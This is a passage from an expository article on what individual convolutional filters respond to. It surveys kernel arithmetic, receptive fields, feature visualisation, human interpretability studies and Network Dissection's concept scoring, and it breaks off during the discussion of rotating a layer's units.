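# What individual convolutional filters respond to, and how well filters transfer between networks and layers

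## What a convolutional filter computes

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that processes images, or other data laid out on a grid, mainly using small arrays of numbers called filters. The numbers, known as weights, start out random, and training adjusts them gradually until the network's outputs are close to the right answers on a large set of example images. A large network has thousands of filters. The term comes from older image processing, where engineers designed filters by hand to sharpen photographs or pick out edges. Because a CNN's filters are produced by training, anyone who wants to know what a particular filter does has to work it out afterwards.

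### One kernel, by hand

The simplest of these arrays is the kernel, a single two-dimensional grid of weights. One example is a 3×3 kernel whose rows are all (-1, 0, 1). To apply it to a 3×3 patch of a grey image, the network multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel at the same position and adds up the nine products. If the patch has 0 in its left column and 10 in its right column, each row contributes (-1 × 0) + (0 × the middle pixel) + (1 × 10) = 10, for a total of 30. Swapping the dark and bright sides gives -30. On a uniform patch of 10s, each row gives -10 + 0 + 10 = 0, so the total is 0. The kernel measures how much brighter the right side of the patch is than the left, and adding the same amount of brightness to every pixel doesn't change the total.

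Convolution is the same sum repeated at every position. Suppose a 5×5 image has 0 in its two left columns and 10 in the other three. The kernel fits in three positions across and three down, and each row of results reads 30, 30, 0: a large value wherever the window straddles the edge, then nothing once it lies wholly in the bright part. The grid of results is a feature map. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give its width for the general case as

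$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1,$$

where i is the width of the input, k that of the kernel, p the number of zeros added as padding on each side, and s the stride, meaning how many pixels the kernel moves at each step. They also stress two properties that set convolution apart from an ordinary matrix multiplication. Each output depends on only a few inputs, and the same weights serve every location. Nine numbers are enough to look for a vertical edge anywhere in a photograph.

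(Strictly, the signal-processing operation called convolution flips the kernel before sliding it, which would turn the 30 above into -30. Machine-learning usage skips the flip. As Dumoulin and Visin note, the two versions are interchangeable when the weights are learned, since training can arrive at the mirrored kernel just as easily.)

### From kernels to filters and units

A colour image has three channels, which are grids of red, green and blue values. A filter for such an image has three kernels, one for each channel. Each kernel slides over its channel, and the filter adds the three results at each position to produce one feature map. Because of this addition, a filter can ignore an edge that one of its kernels responds to. Suppose the red kernel is the one from the grey example, the green kernel is its negative, and the blue kernel is all zeros. At a border between black and white,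 all three channels rise by the same amount, so the filter computes 30 - 30 + 0 = 0. At a border between black and pure red, only the red channel rises, so the filter gives 30.

A layer holds many filters, and each produces one output channel. The next layer treats those channels as its input, so a filter there needs as many kernels as the previous layer had filters. Writing $X_j$ for the input channels, $Y_i$ for the output channels and $*$ for convolution, a standard layer computes

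$$Y_i = \sum_j K_{ij} * X_j,$$

with a separate kernel $K_{ij}$ for every pairing of an input with an output.

The network then usually adds a learned constant to each sum and applies a nonlinear function. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, x), so the 30 stays the same and the -30 becomes 0. After a ReLU, the example kernel gives a positive output for edges that go from dark to bright and 0 for edges that go from bright to dark. Without a nonlinearity, adding layers would gain little, because a stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to one linear layer.

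People use the word "filter" for three things. The first is a kernel, a single grid such as the nine weights above. The second is the filter proper, the set of kernels whose summed results make one output channel. The third is the behaviour of that output channel, or unit, meaning which images make it large and which leave it at zero. Papers use these terms inconsistently. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) call an 11×11×3 array a "kernel", while in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) call a single 7×7 grid a "filter". The third layer of the 2012 network has 384 filters of 256 kernels each, or 98,304 kernels in total, so a statement that is true of most of the kernels need not be true of most of the filters.

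What a unit responds to depends on the layers below it as well as on its own weights. If the (-1, 0, 1) kernel were placed in a late layer, over a feature map that marks where there is fur, the same arithmetic would detect places where fur begins on the right.

### ImageNet, AlexNet and ResNet

Most of the evidence about filters comes from networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over 15 million web images that workers sorted into about 22,000 categories. Researchers generally use the smaller set made for an annual contest, which has roughly 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. They also often use two much smaller sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32×32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes).

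The 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, now called AlexNet, made CNNs the standard tool for such images. It has about 60 million weights and consists of five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before. In the 2012 contest, the averaged predictions of several such networks left the right label out of the top five guesses on 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet also uses max pooling, which slides a small window over each feature map and keeps only the largest value at each position.

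After AlexNet came two deeper networks, VGG, a plain stack of small kernels, and Inception, whose layers run kernels of several sizes side by side. The ResNet family followed in 2015, with versions of 50, 101 and 152 layers. ResNets rely on skip connections, which carry a block's input around the block and add it to the block's output, so signals can reach the network's output by many routes, some passing through far fewer layers than others.

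### How much of the image reaches a unit

A first-layer unit at one position depends only on the pixels under its kernels. A second-layer unit depends on a patch of first-layer values, each of which depends on its own patch of pixels, so its reach is wider. This region of the input is the unit's receptive field. For a network with a single path from input to output, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width as

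$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i,$$

where $k_l$ and $s_l$ are the kernel size and stride of layer l. Two 3×3 layers with stride 1 reach 5 pixels across. If the first of them moves two pixels at a time, the pair reaches 7, since every stride multiplies the contribution of all the layers above it.

AlexNet's first layer has 11×11 kernels and a stride of 4. With pooling layers included, the formula gives receptive fields of 11, 51, 99, 131 and 163 pixels for its five convolutional layers, on an input image 224 pixels wide. First-layer units can therefore respond to little more than a short piece of edge, while the receptive fields of fifth-layer units are large enough to contain a face or a wheel. Araujo and colleagues list a receptive field of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, which is wider than the whole image.

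These figures are upper limits, and the effective area is much smaller. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much a unit's output changes when a given pixel changes slightly. They found that pixels near the centre have the most influence, because they reach the unit by more routes through the network. In one dimension, with two layers of three-wide kernels whose weights are all 1, the five pixels in the field enter the final sum 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 times. With more layers this profile approaches a bell curve, whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the nominal field grows in proportion to the number of layers. Skip connections narrow the effective field further. In a ResNet that Luo and colleagues trained to label street scenes, top-layer units had a nominal field of 505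 pixels and an effective one about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after it. So when someone cuts out a unit's full receptive field to see what activated it, much of the cut-out may have had almost no influence.

### Standard and depthwise separable layers

A standard filter both compares neighbouring positions within each channel and mixes the channels. Depthwise separable convolution splits these operations between two layers. The depthwise layer applies a separate kernel to each input channel without mixing channels, and the pointwise layer then uses 1×1 kernels to form weighted sums across channels at each position. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) points out that the depthwise layer does all the spatial processing.

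To save weights and computation, Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *MobileNets*, built a network for phones and other small devices almost entirely out of such pairs. One of its layers takes 512 channels to 512 channels with 3×3 kernels. A standard layer would need 3 × 3 × 512 × 512 weights, or 2.36 million. The separable version needs 3 × 3 × 512 for the depthwise stage and 512 × 512 for the pointwise stage, or about 0.27 million. Across the whole network, replacing standard layers with separable ones reduced the number of weights from 29.3 million to 4.2 million and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 71.7% to 70.6%.

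For the study of filters, the interest lies in what the split does to the kernels. Babaiee and colleagues write the separable layer as

$$Y_i = \sum_j W_{ij} \, (K_j * X_j),$$

where $W_{ij}$ is a single number. Compared with the standard layer, the kernel has lost one of its indices. Every output channel must use the same kernel on input j and can only scale it up or down. The standard layer in the MobileNet example has 262,144 kernels that training can shape independently; its separable counterpart has 512. (MobileNet also puts a ReLU between the two stages, so there the formula is only approximate.) A depthwise filter is just one kernel, which means that a researcher can print it as a small picture and compare it directly with a kernel from any other layer or network of the same kernel size. The ConvNeXt family, a more recent line of CNNs with 7×7 depthwise kernels, offers plenty to compare: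 its largest models have close to 50,000 of them.

A depthwise kernel shows how a network compares neighbouring positions, but not what it is comparing or which other channels the result is later combined with. That information is elsewhere in the network, and depthwise kernels hold only about 1% of MobileNet's weights.

### What first layers learn

In the first layer of a CNN trained on photographs, two patterns turn up again and again. One is the Gabor filter, a few parallel light and dark stripes that fade out towards the edges of the grid. With vertical stripes its weights follow

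$$g(x, y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2 + y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x}{\lambda} + \varphi\right),$$

where λ is the spacing of the stripes, φ shifts them sideways and σ sets how fast they fade; rotating x and y gives the other orientations. The (-1, 0, 1) kernel is a very coarse relative, with one dark stripe and one bright. The other pattern is the colour blob, a smooth patch that responds to one colour and against its opposite.

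AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters include both types. Krizhevsky and colleagues had to divide the network between two graphics processors with limited communication, and the filters on one became largely indifferent to colour while those on the other became largely colour-specific. This happened on every run, whatever the random starting weights. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, observe that the same patterns appear across datasets and even under training methods that use no labels, and that practitioners suspect a bug when a first layer lacks them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, found mostly these two types in the first layer of every vision model they had examined. The versions in InceptionV1, the 2014 network they mainly studied, are less clean, which they tentatively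 attribute to weak training signals reaching its early layers. They noticed that Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs, one the negative of the other. A ReLU discards negative sums, so a single filter misses edges of the opposite polarity. Units in the next layer combine both filters in a pair to respond to an edge whichever side is bright.

These filters are easy to interpret because their inputs are red, green and blue values, so an 11×11×3 array of weights can be viewed as a small colour image. That image shows the pattern to which the filter responds most strongly, because among all patches with the same sum of squared values, the one proportional to the weights gives the largest output.

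This stops working one layer up. A filter in AlexNet's third layer is a 3×3×256 array whose 256 input channels are the outputs of other learned units, in arbitrary order. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) shows that a car-detecting unit in InceptionV1 responds to windows above wheels, but this required first working out what the unit's inputs respond to. Multiplying the weights of successive layers to trace a unit back towards the pixels helps in some cases and misleads in others. For example, InceptionV1 has boundary detectors that respond equally to a change from fine texture to smooth surface and to the reverse. The two cases cancel in the multiplied weights, so the detectors appear insensitive to texture. Interpretation is also difficult because each unit has many small weights whose combined importance nobody knows.

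Beyond the first layer, it takes experiments to find out what a filter does. Some experiments test whether a single filter's unit represents a recognisable property of images or is only an arbitrary coordinate in a code that the whole layer shares. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) raised the second possibility in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, when they found that random mixtures of units looked as meaningful as the units themselves. Other experiments test whether a filter works in another network or at another depth, which Yosinski and colleagues studied by transplanting layers between networks. A filter that passes one test may fail the other. A unit might detect dogs' faces perfectly and still be useless in a new network, where its kernels would receive unfamiliar channels in a different order, while a plain edge kernel might work in any layer of any network because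 it represents so little by itself.

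## Inspecting the images that excite a filter most

The oldest way to find out what a unit does is to rank many images by how strongly they activate it and look for what the top few have in common. If the top ten all show dogs' faces, the obvious guess is that the unit detects dogs' faces. For a convolutional unit, researchers reduce each image's feature map to one number, usually its average, before ranking. The images can come from the training set or a held-out set.

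The other version of the method makes an image instead of finding one. Activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation, starts from random noise, calculates how a slight change in each pixel would alter the unit's activation, and shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises it. It repeats this many times. In a common form, with $a_i(x)$ for the activation of unit i on image x, the procedure looks for

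$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, \big[\, a_i(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big],$$

where R is a penalty on unnatural-looking images and λ sets its strength. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, credit Erhan and colleagues with introducing the method in 2009. They also point out that the plain version gives noisy pictures, which is why people add penalties of this kind. Some of what makes a visualisation readable therefore comes from the person who designed the penalty.

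In 2012 Le and colleagues trained a network with about a billion weights on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, and found a unit that responded to cats' faces, which became known as the "cat neuron". The images that activated it most showed cats, and so did the image they synthesised to activate it. A year later Zeiler and Fergus displayed the strongest-activating image patches for units throughout a network much like AlexNet. The patches showed edges and textures for units in the low layers, and parts of objects and whole objects for units in the high ones.

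### Single units against random mixtures

Researchers who inspect a layer unit by unit assume that individual units are the right things to look at. Szegedy and colleagues questioned this assumption. A layer with n units maps each image x to a list of n activations, φ(x), which is a point in an n-dimensional space. The units are the axes of that space, but a researcher can rank images along any other direction just as easily.

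They wrote the usual method as

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} \, \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle,$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is a set of held-out images and $e_i$ is the vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply matching entries and add up the results. With $e_i$, that simply returns the activation of unit i. Then they replaced $e_i$ with a random vector v:

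$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} \, \langle \phi(x), v \rangle.$$

The score is now a weighted sum of the activations of all the units in the layer, with random weights. If a layer of three units has activations (2, 0, 5), then $e_3$, which selects the third unit, gives 5, while v = (0.8, 0, -0.6) gives 1.6 - 3 = -1.4. If individual units carried the meaning, we would have little reason to expect the images that score highest on a random weighted sum to have anything in common.

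The first test used a network trained on MNIST, with the MNIST test digits as $\mathcal{I}$. (The paper calls this network convolutional, although the MNIST networks in its list of architectures are fully connected.) Szegedy and colleagues printed a row of top images for each of four units, with a short description under each row. One unit's row mixed 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round stroke at the bottom; another unit seemed to respond to a straight diagonal stroke. They then did the same for four random directions. The row for one direction showed 2s with a loop at the lower left, and another showed digits with a round stroke at the upper right. These rows looked about as consistent as the units' rows. When they repeated the comparison on AlexNet, with ImageNet's validation photographs as $\mathcal{I}$, the rows for both units and random directions again seemed to have a theme.

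They concluded that the natural basis is no better than a random one for inspecting what a layer represents, and that in the high layers the semantic information lies in the space as a whole. They saw a parallel in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Directions in the embedding space encode relations between words, but the embeddings are stable only up to a rotation of the space, so a single coordinate is unlikely to mean anything. If the same is true of CNNs, a filter in a high layer has no meaning of its own, and cataloguing what each unit detects is as arbitrary as cataloguing what random mixtures of units detect.

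The evidence was thin for such a broad claim. Szegedy and colleagues compared the rows by eye, without scoring coherence or using raters who didn't know which rows came from units. The descriptions were also loose. One unit's description is "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and the description of one random direction has a similar "or". An observer could find a description this loose for most rows of handwritten digits. The claim was also about high layers, so it has little bearing on the edge and colour filters of a first layer. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that top images cover only part of the input and don't explain how a layer behaves on the rest.

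### Why coherent top images prove little

Better scoring would not have removed a more basic problem. Top images can be coherent because of how the images cluster, whatever direction one happens to look along. Take an invented layer with two units and three kinds of image, each kind forming a tight cluster:

| Images | Activations | Unit 1, (1, 0) | Unit 2, (0, 1) | Mixture, (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
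| Dogs | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Cars | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Flowers | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |

Unit 1 responds most strongly to the dogs, unit 2 to the cars, and the mixture to the flowers. Someone who saw only the top ten images for each would report a dog detector, a car detector and a flower detector, and couldn't tell which one was the mixture.

As the direction turns from unit 1's axis towards unit 2's, the top images are dogs for about the first 27 degrees, flowers until about 63 degrees, and then cars. In all the remaining directions, including those with negative weights, either dogs or cars come first. Every direction in this layer has a perfectly coherent top row, except at the exact boundaries, so coherence can't be evidence that the axes are special.

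A real layer has hundreds of units and many more clusters. Several clusters may score almost equally high along a random direction, in which case its top row would mix images from all of them. Units could still produce more coherent rows than random directions do, but testing this requires measuring the coherence of each row over many units and many directions.

The table shows another weakness of the method. Unit 1 looks like a dog detector, but flowers activate it two-thirds as strongly as dogs do. Unit 1 therefore sends the next layer a substantial signal for flowers too, which someone who looked only at the top images would miss.

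### Natural and synthetic images in front of raters

Borowski and colleagues replaced the judgement by eye with a task that has right and wrong answers. Participants saw nine reference images that activate a unit of InceptionV1 very strongly and nine at the opposite extreme. Between them were two new photographs, and participants had to pick the one that also activates the unit strongly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The reference images were either photographs from ImageNet or synthetic images from activation maximisation. The two new photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range, because the aim was to estimate people's best possible performance.

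Ten people who already knew about CNNs took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units: 36 sampled from across the network and nine picked because they looked easy to interpret. Participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as reference images and 82% with synthetic images. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. Their correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. A second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and covered 80 units. In the same format, they chose correctly 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. When they saw only a single strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73% with photographs and 64% with synthetic images.

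Laypeople did as well as experts. The hand-picked units did not score significantly higher than the randomly sampled ones, although critics had suspected that the visualisations in publications were flattering selections.

People can use a unit's top images to predict its response to photographs they haven't seen, which would be impossible if units responded to images haphazardly. This neither supports nor weakens the claim about random mixtures, because Borowski and colleagues tested only units. In the invented layer above, participants would score perfectly on both unit 1 and the mixture. Some of the correct answers are also hard to explain, and Borowski and colleagues were often surprised by them when they looked through the trials afterwards.

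### What synthetic images leave out

The participants did better with photographs than with synthetic images, although supporters of feature visualisation had argued that a synthetic image should be more precise because it leaves out the unrelated contents of a scene. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) offer a possible reason in *Don't trust your eyes*: a network processes the synthetic images very differently from photographs.

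Geirhos and colleagues worked with the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class. If the visualisation of the "cat" unit captures what the network uses to recognise cats, then feeding it through the network should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. At each layer, they correlated the two sets of activations and rescaled the result so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored roughly 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the network. In those layers, a cat visualisation was no more similar to photographs of cats than to photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third.

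Some difference in the lowest layers would be harmless, since a drawing and a photograph of a cat also differ in fine texture. But the mismatch extended into layers whose units respond to parts of objects, where a faithful picture of a cat should produce activations similar to those from a real cat. Apparently the optimised image reaches the same final activation through different intermediate activations.

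Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any method of this kind can guarantee. Treat a unit as a function f that assigns an activation to every possible image. A perfect visualisation supplies the images where f is highest and lowest, along with its values there. To understand the unit, in their formalisation, is to be able to predict f(x) for a new image x. A person who ignores the pictures and always answers with the midpoint of the range is never wrong by more than half of it:

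$$\left| f(x) - \frac{f_{\max} + f_{\min}}{2} \right| \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

For neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the pictures can guarantee a smaller error than this, because for every unit there is another possible unit with the same maximum and minimum but very different values in between. For example, suppose two units respond only to an image's overall brightness b, on a scale from 0 to 1. One computes b and the other computes $b^{10}$. Both have a minimum of 0 on a black image and a maximum of 1 on a white one, so their visualisations are identical. But at a brightness of 0.8, the first gives 0.8 and the second about 0.11.

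Assuming that the function is convex, or that it only ever increases with its inputs, still doesn't guarantee accurate prediction. The guarantee fails even for a linear function of several pixels, because the image that maximises it has each pixel fully on or fully off according to the sign of that pixel's weight, which hides the sizes of the weights. Among the types of function considered, accurate prediction was guaranteed only for constants and straight-line functions of a single input.

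This result concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with the 82% that participants achieved and doesn't imply that visualisations are usually wrong. The same reasoning applies to photographs, since the photographs that excite a unit most also show only the upper end of its range.

Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone who can modify a network can also deliberately mislead people who inspect it, by making its visualisations display arbitrary pictures while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. In one demonstration, ImageNet accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. Such deception would matter to a regulator inspecting a network that someone else had trained. For ordinary research, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to come up with hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

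### Harder questions and larger networks

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and there was some reason to hope that later networks would be easier to interpret, because in a network with more units, fewer unrelated features should have to share one. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the two-choice task to more than 1,900 crowd workers and collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. About 76,000 responses passed every quality check. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's roughly one million.

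With photographs as references, the results for all nine networks were around 80%, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. The ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, a kind of network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another, did slightly worse than InceptionV1. Photographs helped more than synthetic images in every network for which Zimmermann and colleagues produced both. They also looked for ways to identify readable units in advance, but neither a sharply localised peak in the feature map nor a tendency to respond to few images was a good predictor of readability.

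These scores came from the easiest version of the task, with test photographs from the extremes of each unit's range. For two of the networks, a standard ResNet-50 and one trained on the larger dataset, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same reference images but drew the test photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, then the 95th, then the 85th. Accuracy fell steeply at the first step, to the 99th percentile, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. Images at the 99th percentile still activate the unit very strongly, and activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate group of extreme images that might follow different rules. A person who can name a unit after seeing its top images may therefore have little idea how it responds to nearly all other images. Unit 1 in the invented layer, with its unsuspected response to flowers, is a small example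 of this.

The task may exaggerate people's understanding even at the extremes, because the weakly activating images can reveal the answer. If these all show monkeys and one of the two test photographs shows a monkey, the other is probably correct, and a participant can choose it without knowing what the unit detects. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which contain almost no information about it. If the weakly activating images didn't help, accuracy should have dropped to 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50, over 2,480 trials with 62 participants, and 53.6% for a vision transformer, over 1,840 trials with 46 participants.

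ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves margins of 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, and conclude that the transformer is the more readable network. That conclusion depends on the method of correction. ResNet-50's baseline of 60% left only 40 points to gain, and it gained 57.5% of them. The transformer gained 56.9% of its possible 46.4 points, so the two are about equal by this measure. With either correction, small differences between networks on this task mean little, and 50% is too low a baseline for judging how much people learned from the top images.

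Later comparisons show no sign that newer networks are becoming more readable. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, scored units automatically and found that readability falls as classification performance rises. Colin and colleagues later tested six vision transformers with a task that can't be solved by elimination. Participants studied a feature's top images, with heatmaps showing where it was active, then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. The features were directions instead of units, and came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions at a time.

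A transformer trained on labelled images scored 86 for readability, where 50 is chance, while four newer general-purpose models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80. None of the three measures of performance correlated significantly with readability, although with six networks only a very strong correlation would have been significant. Features active in small, confined regions were easier to understand. In 2023, by contrast, localised peaks did not predict which units were readable, but that result compared individual units rather than averages across whole transformers.

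When participants described the features in words, they were most confident about those of DINOv2, a model trained without labels. But DINOv2 came last in the clicking task, and different people's descriptions of its features agreed least. Feeling sure that one understands a row of images is therefore weak evidence of understanding it, and Szegedy and colleagues had no other evidence in 2014.

### Units against directions found by search

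The experiments on units don't show how other directions in the same layer would have scored. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) made that comparison without human raters in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They scored each direction by the average similarity among its top five images. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in another trained network. To check the score, they used LPIPS to answer the same two-choice questions as the 2023 crowd workers. Its agreement with people's answers reached 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but only in the early layers of a ResNet-50. They therefore concentrated on an early layer with 256 units, in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

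To find other directions, they used K-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, and took the direction of each cluster's centre. These directions scored higher than the units. They also did better in the two-choice task when a program answered it by comparing colours, LPIPS values or class labels, with the largest advantage for colour.

In the invented layer, K-means would find the dogs, the cars and the flowers and assign one direction to each, so we should expect such directions to have coherent top images. The advantage may also owe little to what the network has learned, since Klindt and colleagues found a similar gap in untrained networks with random weights. Even in an untrained network, images that look alike produce similar activations, which a clustering algorithm can group together.

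They also examined simple mixtures, adding the standardised activations of two units and computing

$$\text{Synergy}(a, b) = II(a + b) - \max[\,II(a),\, II(b)\,],$$

where II is the similarity score. A large fraction of pairs came out negative, meaning that the mixture was less coherent than the better of the two units, though a fair number came out positive. This is closer to Szegedy and colleagues' random directions than the K-means result is, and at first sight it favours units. But the formula is demanding. A mixture halfway between a good unit and a poor one counts as a loss, even though it is no worse than a typical unit.

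People did take part in the comparison by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They recruited 481 participants, of whom 392 completed the experiments successfully, and tested 80 units from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG16. Each unit had a partner direction. To find it, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated the unit most and arranged the whole layer's activations on them in a matrix A, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. They then approximated A as a product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries,

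$$A \approx Z D^{\top}.$$

The ten columns of D are directions, and Z gives the amount of each direction in each image. The unit's partner was the direction that was most often the strongest in the 300 images, so it described a pattern common among the unit's top images.

One group of participants saw the top images for the units, and another saw the top images for the partner directions. The first experiment used the standard two-choice task. In the other two experiments, the weakly activating images came from the same categories as the strongly activating ones where possible, to make it harder to answer by elimination.

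| Network and task | Units | Partner directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with the directions than with the units each time, and in ResNet-50 the gap nearly doubled once the categories matched. The advantage also increased with depth, as people did better on directions from deeper layers in both networks but showed no significant trend for units. A gradient-based estimate of how much each network's output depends on these patterns was about equal for directions and units in ResNet-50 and slightly higher for directions in VGG16, so the directions matter to the networks' output as well as being easier for people to interpret. Colin and colleagues warn that matching the categories only partly prevented people from answering by elimination.

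These figures also complicate comparisons between networks. ResNet-50's units are about as readable as VGG16's, but its partner directions are more readable. They are also spread over more units, which Colin and colleagues take as a sign of greater superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has units. When raters see only single units, as in the comparison of nine networks, a low score may mean that the network's features are hard to interpret or just that they don't line up with individual units.

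These results only partly support Szegedy and colleagues' claim. They support the idea that units in high layers are not the best place to look for meaning, since better directions exist and people can recognise them. But an algorithm had to search for those directions, whereas the 2014 claim was that any random direction would do as well as a unit. Units could be worse than the best directions and still much better than random ones. None of these experiments showed raters the top images of random directions, and the automated scores depend on resemblance among a handful of images, which is a poor guide, as the cluster example shows. A fairer test would score units and random directions on all their strong responses, against concepts that people had labelled beforehand.

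## Scoring filters against labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues scored units instead of judging them by eye. They treat a unit's feature map as a guess at which pixels of an image show a concept, such as a lamp, and measure how accurate the guess is across a large set of images already labelled with concepts. Because the labels exist before anyone looks at the unit, nobody can fit a loose description to it afterwards.

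### From feature map to score

The images come from Broden (short for "broadly and densely labelled"), which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. It covers 1,197 concepts in six categories: colours, textures, materials, parts of objects, objects and scenes. Most labels mark individual pixels, but a texture or scene label applies to the whole image. A pixel can carry several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

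The first step is to run every image through the network and find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images. This level becomes that unit's threshold, so units with large activations have no advantage over units with small ones. The feature map is much coarser than the image (14×14 values in VGG's last convolutional layer), so the next step is to enlarge it to the size of the label mask by interpolating between neighbouring values. The pixels whose interpolated values reach the threshold form the unit's predicted region.

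The score for unit k and concept c is the intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|},$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels in image x on which the unit fires, $L_c(x)$ is the set labelled with the concept, and the bars count pixels. Suppose a unit fires on 100 pixels, the concept covers 150, and the two overlap on 50. The union contains 100 + 150 - 50 = 200 pixels, so the score is 50/200 = 0.25. Only a unit that fired on exactly the concept's pixels would score 1. The sums run over the whole dataset before the division, leaving out images that have no label in the concept's category.

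Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04, and they label it with the concept that gave that score. They rate a whole layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts its units detect, so ten dog detectors count as one.

The cut-off is lenient. In the example, an overlap of 10 pixels would be enough (10/240 = 0.042), even though 90 of the unit's 100 pixels would lie outside the concept. The cut-off is still well above chance, since a mask covering a random 0.5% of pixels has an expected IoU of at most about 0.005 with any concept. But a mask this small can't pass the test for very common concepts. If a colour covers more than an eighth of all pixels, its IoU with a mask of 0.5% can't exceed 0.005/0.125 = 0.04, even if the unit responds only to that colour. Actual scores vary widely. Among networks trained on scenes, the best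 train detector in a ResNet-152 scored 0.293 and the best house detector in VGG scored 0.070. Bau and colleagues found that moving the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

### Rotating the layer

Bau and colleagues used the detector count to test Szegedy and colleagues' claim that units are no more meaningful than random directions. If the claim is right, replacing the units with random directions should change which concepts a layer detects but not how many. If training instead aligns units with concepts, the number should fall.

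"Network Dissection" took the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. At every position, it multiplied the list of 256 activations by a random rotation matrix Q. Each entry of the new list is a random mixture of all the old units, and the paper scored each mixture as if it were a unit. To rotate the layer gradually, it used fractional powers $Q^\alpha$, with α going from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full rotation) in steps of 0.2. In two dimensions, if Q turned the plane by 90 degrees, $Q^{0.2}$ would turn it by 18 degrees.

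The number of unique detectors fell as the rotation increased, and the fully rotated layer had 80% fewer than the original. In a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365, a related set of scenes. The count dropped substantially in both, and by more in the Places365 network, which had more detectors to begin with.

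The rotation destroys no information. If f(x) is the layer's output and g is the rest of the network, a new network can undo the rotation before continuing:

$$g\big(Q^\top Q f(x)\big) = g\big(f(x)\big).$$

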